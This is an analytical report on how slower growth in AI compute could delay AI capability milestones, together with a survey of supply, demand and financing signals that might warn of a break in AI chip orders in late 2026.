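Whitfill and colleagues checked whether γ is constant using two families of openly available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family has models of several sizes trained with nearly the same algorithms, so models within a family differ mainly in compute. If γ is constant, a plot of time horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should be a straight line with the same slope for both families.

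The researchers estimated most of the time horizons from scores on other benchmarks, and measured some Llama models directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. One slope for all 30 data points explained 91% of the variation left after allowing for differences between model families and benchmarks. But the line flattened for the largest models. This may be because Meta trained all the Llama sizes on the same text, so the larger models had less text relative to their size. After the researchers corrected for this, the single slope explained 95%.

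At a slope of 0.45, ten times the training compute gives a time horizon 2.8 times as long. The fit is good over about four orders of magnitude, but two model families are a small sample, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the result decisive. It also covers only the link from training compute to time horizon. The effect of a slowdown depends just as much on the assumption that algorithms improve in step with compute for experiments.

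### The projected delays

OpenAI's projections ran to 2030, and Whitfill and colleagues assumed that its compute would keep growing afterwards at the rate projected for 2029 to 2030. On that path, AI models could complete one-month tasks with a 50% success rate in 2033, four years later than if compute growth didn't slow. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years.

Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period. If growth slows to half its old rate at the start of 2028, a milestone expected at the start of 2029 on the old trend arrives one year late, and one expected at the start of 2032 arrives four years late.

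The delays could be longer if the flattening at the top of the chart is real. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed γ to fall as compute grew, the delay for one-week tasks rose from two years to seven. Adding human researchers to the model made little difference, since halving compute growth still reduced growth in time horizons by about 45%, compared with 50% without them.

The same formula implies that, for a lab with a constant share of the world's compute, two years of flat spending from 2027 would bring as much progress as about 14 months of continued growth. If new capacity were down 30% instead, those two years would bring the equivalent of eight months.

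### Progress without more compute

Whitfill and colleagues deliberately exclude the possibility that AI speeds up AI research by itself. In their main model, only compute limits progress in algorithms, so adding a million AI researchers would make no difference. They say their forecasts hold only until AI can improve its own software without more chips.

Their other premise, steady growth in time horizons, already looks doubtful. Epoch AI found that growth in its own index of AI capabilities sped up by 90% in April 2024, and growth in METR's time horizons by 40% that October. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributes it to reasoning models. These models work through a problem step by step before answering, and developers train them with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts.

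Compute growth didn't speed up at the same time. *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth in time horizons at tenfold a year, which by the formula would have required compute to grow more than 13-fold a year. It concludes that AI capabilities depend less on compute than people used to believe. But reasoning could be a one-time gain, and the paper's best guess was that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027.

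The December disclosure from Anthropic is stronger evidence. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses how well models predict text before reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three versions of Claude Sonnet were almost equally good at this but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. It also reports that algorithmic progress has outpaced compute growth, and that even some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

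But Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year, and some of it paid for the experiments that produced the better algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues' model predicts fast algorithmic progress when compute is expanding rapidly. Kaplan's evidence contradicts the model only if algorithms would have improved as quickly with fewer experiments, and nobody has tested that.

The disclosure raises a problem for the assumption that training compute and experiment compute grow together. If a lab's training compute stayed flat while its experiment compute grew fourfold a year, the formula would give 1.8-fold yearly growth in time horizons, much slower than the actual trend. Anthropic hasn't published enough to show how close it came to this scenario. If it came close, algorithms must have improved faster than the model allows.

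Better algorithms don't always produce equal improvements in models, either. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cites an estimate by METR that the rate at which OpenAI's models improved at predicting text was four to ten times higher in 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Progress on measures of what the models can do sped up much less.

### How much AI could make up for missing chips

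Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish expects AI's growing role in research to speed up progress even if training runs don't get much bigger, but he also says compute remains an important foundation for AI research.

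Estimates of the speed-up so far vary widely. *My picture of the present in AI* puts it at 1.6-fold for engineering work but only 1.15- to 1.2-fold for AI progress overall, because engineering is one part of research and compute for experiments also limits progress. The November newsletter *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports that outside evaluators found Anthropic's pace had doubled.

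Linford probably meant METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which had appeared two days earlier. METR warns that much of the evidence it saw has several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

If a lab's compute growth dropped from 3.5-fold to 1.5-fold a year, its research workforce, human and AI together, would have to grow about ninefold a year to keep time horizons on trend, according to the version of Whitfill and colleagues' model that includes researchers. OpenAI's human staff has been growing 1.6-fold a year, so AI would have to make up the difference.

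A workforce of AI agents also needs chips. If the number of agents that each unit of compute can run keeps growing at the 1.77-fold pace that Li's figures imply, 1.5 times the compute can run 2.7 times as many agents. The rest of the ninefold growth, a factor of about 3.5, would have to come from more capable agents, smaller models, or chips taken from other work. A lab might manage that for a year or two while AI is taking over research from people, but it would need another factor of 3.5 every year after that.

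Some algorithmic improvements may also depend on scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a new model design saves 10% of the compute in a small training run but makes a large one four times as efficient. If compute stopped growing, these gains would shrink too. Davidson thinks the effect is small because AI companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months, and training runs don't grow much in that time.

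A slowdown in chip sales would not immediately limit the size of training runs. If Nesov is right, training the Opus 4 models took about 25,000 H100s, equivalent to only 2% of the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025. The company could train a model with several times as much compute without adding chips, by giving fewer to experiments and customers. But it would then run fewer experiments to improve its algorithms, or earn less revenue to buy more chips.

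## Which signals would warn of a break?

Rental prices for AI chips and the borrowing costs of weaker cloud companies would probably give the earliest useful warning of a drop in AI chip orders. Share prices often fall sooner, but they also give many false alarms. Companies tend to cut their investment plans only after a downturn has started.

In early December 2026, the signals were mixed. Rental prices for AI chips were rising and ASML could not keep up with demand, but chip shares had lost a quarter of their value over October and November.

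A break here means a stall or a contraction in new capacity. Even a sudden cut in orders would take time to affect deliveries, because TSMC makes a processor die about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships. Someone who noticed the cut immediately would have about four months' warning.

### Supply signals

| Signal | What it measures | Lead over chip deliveries | Before the 2001, 2018 and 2022 downturns | Late 2026 |
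|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders for lithography and other tools | Capacity that chipmakers want to add | 2–4 years, for delivery, installation and ramp | Strong until late 2000; fell in late 2018, along with memory prices; at a record in 2022 | ASML expects to fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028 |
| TSMC's capex guidance | Planned fabs and packaging lines | 1–3 years | Cut during 2001, in July 2018 and in October 2022 | $60–64 billion for 2026, unchanged in October |
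| Memory makers' capex guidance | Planned memory fabs | 2–3 years | Cut after prices had started to fall | Micron plans $25 billion for half a year, then more |
| Packaging tool orders | New CoWoS lines | About a year | No useful record | TSMC reportedly aims for at least 200,000 wafers a month in 2027 |

Tool orders come furthest ahead of deliveries. Sterling reported for Reuters that ASML takes six to 18 months to fill an order. The chipmaker then has to install the machine and ramp up production. A machine ordered in December 2026 might reach full output between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

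A jump in equipment orders therefore shows that chipmakers are confident now, but it also means they will have more chips to sell in a few years, whether or not demand lasts. In April 2026 ASML said its customers were bringing forward their expansion plans because demand exceeded supply. According to Heise's *Lithography systems*, memory makers now account for most of ASML's revenue. These orders make a memory glut around 2029 more likely, even though investors usually treat strong orders as good news.

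Tool orders have a poor record as a warning of weak demand. ASML took a record €8.9 billion of orders in the third quarter of 2022, when memory sales were already collapsing. In October 2024, ASML (2024) reported quarterly orders of only €2.6 billion, and its shares dropped sharply. Van Gerven (2025) reported in *ASML cautions against euphoria after solid quarter* that orders recovered to €7.1 billion in the next quarter. ASML's 2025 sales were €32.7 billion, near the middle of the range it had forecast when it reported the weak orders.

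ASML no longer publishes its quarterly orders. *ASML to stop publishing most-closely watched metric* (Reuters, 2025) reports that the company considered them too "lumpy" and said its own sales forecasts were a better guide. ASML (2026) reported the last figure, €13.2 billion for the final quarter of 2025. But the company's forecasts have been cautious. In October 2025, ASML (2025) said only that it didn't expect 2026 sales to fall below 2025's. It now expects €44 billion to €45 billion, at least 35% more than in 2025.

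Nordqvist (2026) reports in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* that customers raised their forecasts again in October and that some are interested in ordering machines for 2029 and 2030. Those customers haven't committed to orders and can still change their minds. ASML also earned €3.29 billion, or 28% of its sales that quarter, from servicing and upgrading machines that customers already had. Upgrades deserve more attention because they can add output without a new fab.

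Orders for packaging tools are the most specific supply signal for AI compute, since hardly anyone outside AI uses CoWoS. They are also easier to interpret than lithography orders because the tools have shorter lead times. TSMC doesn't publish these orders, so outsiders depend on what its suppliers tell the trade press.

### Demand signals

| Signal | What it measures | Lead over chip deliveries | Before the 2001, 2018 and 2022 downturns | Late 2026 |
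|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU rental prices | How scarce usable compute is today | 4–12 months, because cloud companies order less after rents fall | No comparable data; gaming card prices fell for months before Nvidia's 2022 bust | B200 spot rent up 28% from May to November |
| Inventories | Chips that buyers own but don't yet use | 3–6 months, because buyers use these chips first | High each time, but outsiders mostly found out after orders fell | Memory makers' stocks at historic lows in mid-2026; little is known about buyers' stocks |
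| Cancelled or deferred orders | Changes in buyers' plans | About 4 months, the time it takes to make a chip | Came with the downturns, not before them | Dell and other suppliers still have large backlogs |
| Gap between DRAM spot and contract prices | Whether memory has become scarcer since large buyers agreed their prices | 1–2 quarters ahead of contract prices; only loosely linked to AI chips | Spot prices fell first in 2000, 2018 and 2021 | Contract prices still rising, but TrendForce expects smaller rises in 2027 |

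In a shortage, weaker demand shows up in prices before it shows up in deliveries. Suppose AI companies want 130 chips and suppliers can make only 100. If demand falls by 20%, to 104, suppliers still sell all 100, but waiting times get shorter and companies renting chips bid less against each other.

If price-performance improves 1.35- to 1.49-fold a year, the rent for a given amount of computing power should fall by 26% to 33% a year even when demand is healthy. Rents would suggest a glut only if they fell faster than that, for the newest chips as well as for old ones, but in 2026 they rose.

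Rental data are also sparse. EconoTimes reported that the advertised H100 price for mid-October came from 36 listings and was well above the average price in completed rentals. Anyone who compares one month's advertised price with the next month's completed-rental price could mistake the difference for a crash. The number of sold-out providers may be a better early signal than advertised prices.

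Spending on AI models is a mixed signal. According to EconoTimes, it grew 8% from October to November 2026, after growing 40% the month before. No industry could have kept up 40% a month for long, and 8% a month is still 2.5-fold a year, the same rate at which new AI compute has been growing. It is more worrying for providers that token prices fell while GPU rents rose. If a price war was part of the cause, AI companies will have less money to spend on chips even though people are using AI more.

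The DRAM spot price used to be one of the better warnings, because a computer maker that can buy memory on the open market for less than its contract price will ask for a lower price at the next negotiation. Long-term agreements have weakened this signal by slowing changes in contract prices. The spot market also covers a smaller share of sales than before, so a few desperate or overstocked buyers can move it.

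### Financing signals

| Signal | What it measures | Lead over chip deliveries | Before the 2001, 2018 and 2022 downturns | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers' capex guidance | What hyperscalers plan to spend | Up to a year | Telecom companies cut spending in 2001, hyperscalers slowed in early 2019, and Meta cut its plans in late 2022 | The four largest plan up to $740 billion for 2026 |
| Free cash flow | How much buyers can spend without outside money | 1–2 years, because savings and loans fill the gap at first | Negative at many telecom builders before 2001; healthy at hyperscalers in 2018; negative at Amazon in 2022 | Negative at Alphabet, Meta and Amazon in the third quarter |
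| Bond spreads | Extra interest that lenders charge riskier borrowers | 6–12 months, because today's loans pay for next year's chips | Widened during 2000; only late in 2018; in early 2022, as interest rates rose | Investors sold CoreWeave's bonds in October |
| Lease terms | How firmly tenants commit to data centers | 1–2 years, because the building comes before the chips | No comparable record | Leases of up to 30 years |
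| Chip share prices | What investors expect chip companies to earn | 4–8 months ahead of chip sales | Peaked in March 2000, in the first half of 2018 and in December 2021 | 36% below the June record |

S&P Global divides an investment boom into four phases: build, stretch, overshoot and digest. The boom turns when the return on the next investment no longer exceeds the cost of financing it. Outsiders can follow the cost of financing daily in bond prices, but they can't see the return on the next data center, which the companies themselves may not know until the data center has been running for a year or two.

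Higher interest rates alone would add little to the cost of AI chips. A company that borrows $100 for chips and repays it in equal annual installments over five years pays $23.58 a year at 5.75% interest and $25.38 at 8.5%, the two rates in Anthropic's TPU deal. The payment rises by less than 8% because most of it repays the amount borrowed. Wider spreads therefore matter mainly as a sign that lenders doubt the borrower and may refuse to lend at any rate if their doubts grow.

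Warning signs should appear first among the weakest borrowers. CoreWeave borrows heavily to buy chips that it rents to others, and its bondholders were selling by October 15, 2026, according to a headline at 24/7 Wall St. Holloway (2026) also treated worries about CoreWeave's credit as a real market signal in *Chip Stocks' Losing-Streak Claims Diverge as SOXX Slides 11.6%*. But hyperscalers buy most AI chips, and they can borrow far more cheaply. Trouble at CoreWeave would be a stronger warning for AI compute if it spread to Oracle, the hyperscaler with the weakest credit.

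Shorter leases, or leases with more ways to exit, would be another early sign of doubt. Most leases are private, so outsiders usually learn of these changes from analysts or from companies' reports of their commitments.

### What turned first in 2022

The downturn that began in 2022 shows which signals come first. DRAM spot prices had been falling for months when chip shares peaked in December 2021. World chip sales peaked in May 2022. Nvidia warned investors about weak gaming sales in August, Micron cut its investment plans in September, and TSMC cut its own in October, while ASML was still taking record orders.

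This sequence makes sense because prices can change every day, while companies revise their budgets only a few times a year. Companies are even slower to cancel tool orders, because they could lose their place in the queue and wait more than a year for another tool.

Prices and shares moved first in 2022, and budgets and tool orders changed only after the downturn had begun. Free cash flow is not clearly an early or a late signal, because it can stay negative for years while lenders are willing to fund the company. It shows how vulnerable a company is but not when trouble will start.

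These signals correctly warned of a bust in memory, phones and PCs, but a forecast of AI compute based on them would have been badly wrong, because new AI compute grew about sixfold in 2023. An index of all chip companies is a poor guide to AI unless AI drives most of those companies' profits, as it does now.

### Warnings since 2021

| Date | Warning | What followed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Morgan Stanley predicts a memory "winter" | Prices slipped in late 2021 and collapsed from mid-2022 | Right, but almost a year early |
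| September 2024 | Morgan Stanley warns again and downgrades SK hynix | Ordinary DRAM weakened, HBM kept growing, and memory ran short in late 2025 | False alarm |
| October 2024 | ASML's quarterly orders drop to €2.6 billion | €7.1 billion in the next quarter | False alarm |
| January 2025 | Nvidia loses 17% in a day after DeepSeek releases a cheap, capable model | Hyperscaler capex grew 73% in 2025 | False alarm |
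| February 2025 | Analysts report that Microsoft cancelled data center leases | Microsoft plans to spend about $170 billion in 2026 | False alarm |
| October–December 2026 | The chip index loses a quarter of its value in two months | Not yet known | Open |

Each false alarm began with a correct observation. Ordinary DRAM prices did weaken after Morgan Stanley's second warning, but the bank also predicted an oversupply of HBM, and AI companies bought all of it. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a strong model with relatively little compute. Investors concluded that AI companies would need fewer chips, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value on January 27, 2025. But compute was scarce, so AI companies used the more efficient methods to do more work and kept ordering chips.

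The Microsoft reports came from the investment bank TD Cowen, which said Microsoft had given up leases for a couple of hundred megawatts. Microsoft replied that it still planned to spend more than $80 billion that fiscal year. TD Cowen later reported that Google and Meta had taken over some of the abandoned capacity. A cancelled lease shows that one company has changed its plans, but it is weak evidence about total demand until someone checks whether another tenant has moved in.

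Four false alarms in six months are a good reason not to panic about the next warning, but a weaker reason to ignore it, because warnings look false for as long as a boom lasts. Morgan Stanley's record also shows that a forecast without a date is hard to score. Memory prices have crashed every few years, so a bank that keeps predicting a crash will eventually be right.

### The fall in chip shares in autumn 2026

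The PHLX Semiconductor Index, which tracks large chip companies, fell 15.4% in October and 11.7% in November, or 25.3% over the two months. Ehsan (2026) notes in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* that the index had last dropped more than 10% in two consecutive months in 2008. It had also done so in 2000, 2002 and 2004.

This pattern has predicted downturns about as well as a coin toss. It appeared in 2000, and world chip sales fell 32% the next year. It appeared again in 2002 and 2004, but sales grew by about 18% in 2003 and 7% in 2005. When it appeared in 2008, sales were already falling. It did not appear before the busts of 2019 and 2023.

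The slide began with bad news about credit rather than chips. On October 14 ASML's shares rose after it reported order interest for 2030, according to MarketWatch's *Chip bellwether ASML says customers are already asking to place orders* (2026). The next day the chip index fell as much as 3.6% while CoreWeave's bondholders were selling. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Philadelphia Semiconductor Index drops 3.6% to its lowest level* (2026) contrasts the drop with TSMC's recent report of 41% revenue growth. Both signals could be accurate, because TSMC's revenue reflects orders from months earlier, while share prices reflect what investors expect next year.

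In November, Nvidia's shares fell 25% and those of the network chip maker Marvell fell 26%, but Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, fell less than 1%. If investors had expected spending on all AI chips to collapse, Broadcom should have fallen too. Investors may instead have expected Nvidia to lose customers to Google, or worried about problems specific to Nvidia.

The fall on December 4 looked more like a reaction to worries about AI demand in general. The index lost 6.4%, one session after closing above 10,000, and this time Broadcom fell 7.8% and AMD 8%. *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%* (Ehsan, 2026) links the drop to a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and almost 20% below its internal target. Nvidia had also announced that it would file its quarterly report late.

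OpenAI has committed to spending much more than it earns. CFi.CN's *OpenAI营收不及预期 AI全产业链遭重挫* (2026), a short Chinese market report and not a strong source, puts OpenAI's computing commitments up to 2030 at $750 billion and its cash at a little over $130 billion. Spread evenly over four years, those commitments come to about $188 billion a year, nearly four times OpenAI's current revenue. The report also says that OpenAI has postponed its stock market listing to 2027 and now hopes to raise $20 billion instead of $30 billion.

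OpenAI's revenue was flat, but Anthropic's annualized revenue reached $81 billion at the end of October. This brought their combined total to about $131 billion, a quarter more than in August, so flat revenue at OpenAI doesn't mean that demand for AI is flat. Customers seem to have moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, which is bad for companies that built data centers for OpenAI but may not reduce the total number of chips in use.

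Interest rates are another possible cause. CFi.CN reports that the yield on ten-year US government bonds was above 5%, and higher yields reduce what investors will pay for profits that are years away. Share prices had also risen so much beforehand that, even after the fall, the index was 32% higher than at the start of 2026.

The next few months should show whether the fall in share prices was a warning. Oracle and Broadcom report results in the week after December 4, and the hyperscalers usually give their new capex plans around the end of January. Share prices peaked on June 22. If they peaked four to eight months before chip sales, as in earlier downturns, sales should peak by late February 2027. Rising memory prices could hide a peak in total sales, so sales of logic chips will be the better test.

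### Combining the signals

Bayes' rule shows how much a signal should change an estimate. It works with odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the signal if a stall is coming ÷ chance of the signal if not)

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not a forecast. Chip downturns have occurred about every 4.4 years, so suppose the chance of a stall in new AI compute within a year starts at 20%. The odds of a stall are then 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25.

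Suppose chip shares now fall by a quarter. Assume that such a fall comes before 50% of stalls, because the two-month pattern appeared in two of the last four downturns, and that it also happens in 20% of other years, because AI shares swing so much. The fall then multiplies the odds of a stall by 0.5 ÷ 0.2, or 2.5, which raises them from 0.25 to 0.625, a probability of 38%.

Then investors sell the bonds of indebted cloud companies. Suppose this happens before 50% of stalls and in 25% of other years. If we count the sell-off as independent evidence, it doubles the odds of a stall to 1.25, a probability of 56%. But the same news often moves both shares and bonds. If shares have already fallen, bonds might fall 90% of the time when a stall is coming and 75% of the time when it isn't. The sell-off should then multiply the odds by only 0.9 ÷ 0.75, or 1.2.

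Finally, GPU rents are still rising. Suppose rents are rising before 30% of stalls and in 60% of other years, regardless of what shares and bonds have done. Rising rents then halve the odds of a stall.

| Evidence so far | Each signal counted separately | Shared cause taken into account |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 20% | 20% |
| Chip shares fall by a quarter | 38% | 38% |
| Investors sell cloud companies' bonds | 56% | 43% |
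| GPU rents keep rising | 38% | 27% |

A single cause can easily be counted as several warnings. On December 4, AMD fell 8%, Oracle about 8%, and CoreWeave and Nebius, another company that rents out AI chips, more than 11%. Investors were reacting mostly to the same report about OpenAI's revenue.

Positive signals overlap in the same way. ASML's forecasts, TSMC's budget and the memory makers' contracts all depend on what a few hyperscalers plan to spend, so they don't independently confirm that AI demand is strong. All three could weaken soon after the hyperscalers changed their plans. Chip rental prices and AI companies' revenue add more information because they depend on what customers pay now, though these two also overlap a little, since AI labs rent many of the chips.

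### Supply, demand or money?

The same fall in new capacity could have different causes, and each would leave a different pattern:

| Signal | Supply limit | Drop in demand | Financing squeeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU rents | High or rising | Falling, even for the newest chips | Steady or rising, as fewer new clusters open |
| Memory and packaging prices | High | Falling | Falling after buyers cut orders |
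| Unused chips | Few | Piling up at cloud companies | Piling up at chip designers |
| Buyers' capex | Below budget because parts arrive late | Cut by most buyers | Cut by indebted buyers first |
| Bond spreads | Little changed | Wider after AI revenue weakens | Wider while AI revenue still grows |
| AI companies' revenue | Growing, with limits on use | Flat or falling | Growing until they run short of compute |

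GPU rents are the best way to tell weak demand from a lack of money, since chip orders and suppliers' share prices fall in both cases. Rents fall if people want less AI, but rise if people still want it and cloud companies can't borrow enough to buy more chips. Rents could also fall despite strong demand if a wave of bankruptcies led lenders to seize chips and rent them out at very low prices.

Conditions in late 2026 best fit a supply limit, because rents are up and processor wafers, memory and packaging are all scarce. The sale of CoreWeave's bonds looks like the start of a financing squeeze, though it is narrow so far. OpenAI's flat revenue could be an early sign of weaker demand, but Anthropic's growth is evidence against that.

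One cause can also lead to another. If OpenAI's revenue stayed flat, lenders might charge Oracle and CoreWeave more for loans, and the two companies might then order fewer chips even while Anthropic was still looking for compute. Chip designers would offer the unsold chips to buyers with more cash. New capacity would keep growing if Microsoft, Google or Anthropic took the chips quickly enough, as Google and Meta did with Microsoft's data center space in 2025. Those buyers would have to want more chips than they can already get, and rising rents suggest that they do.
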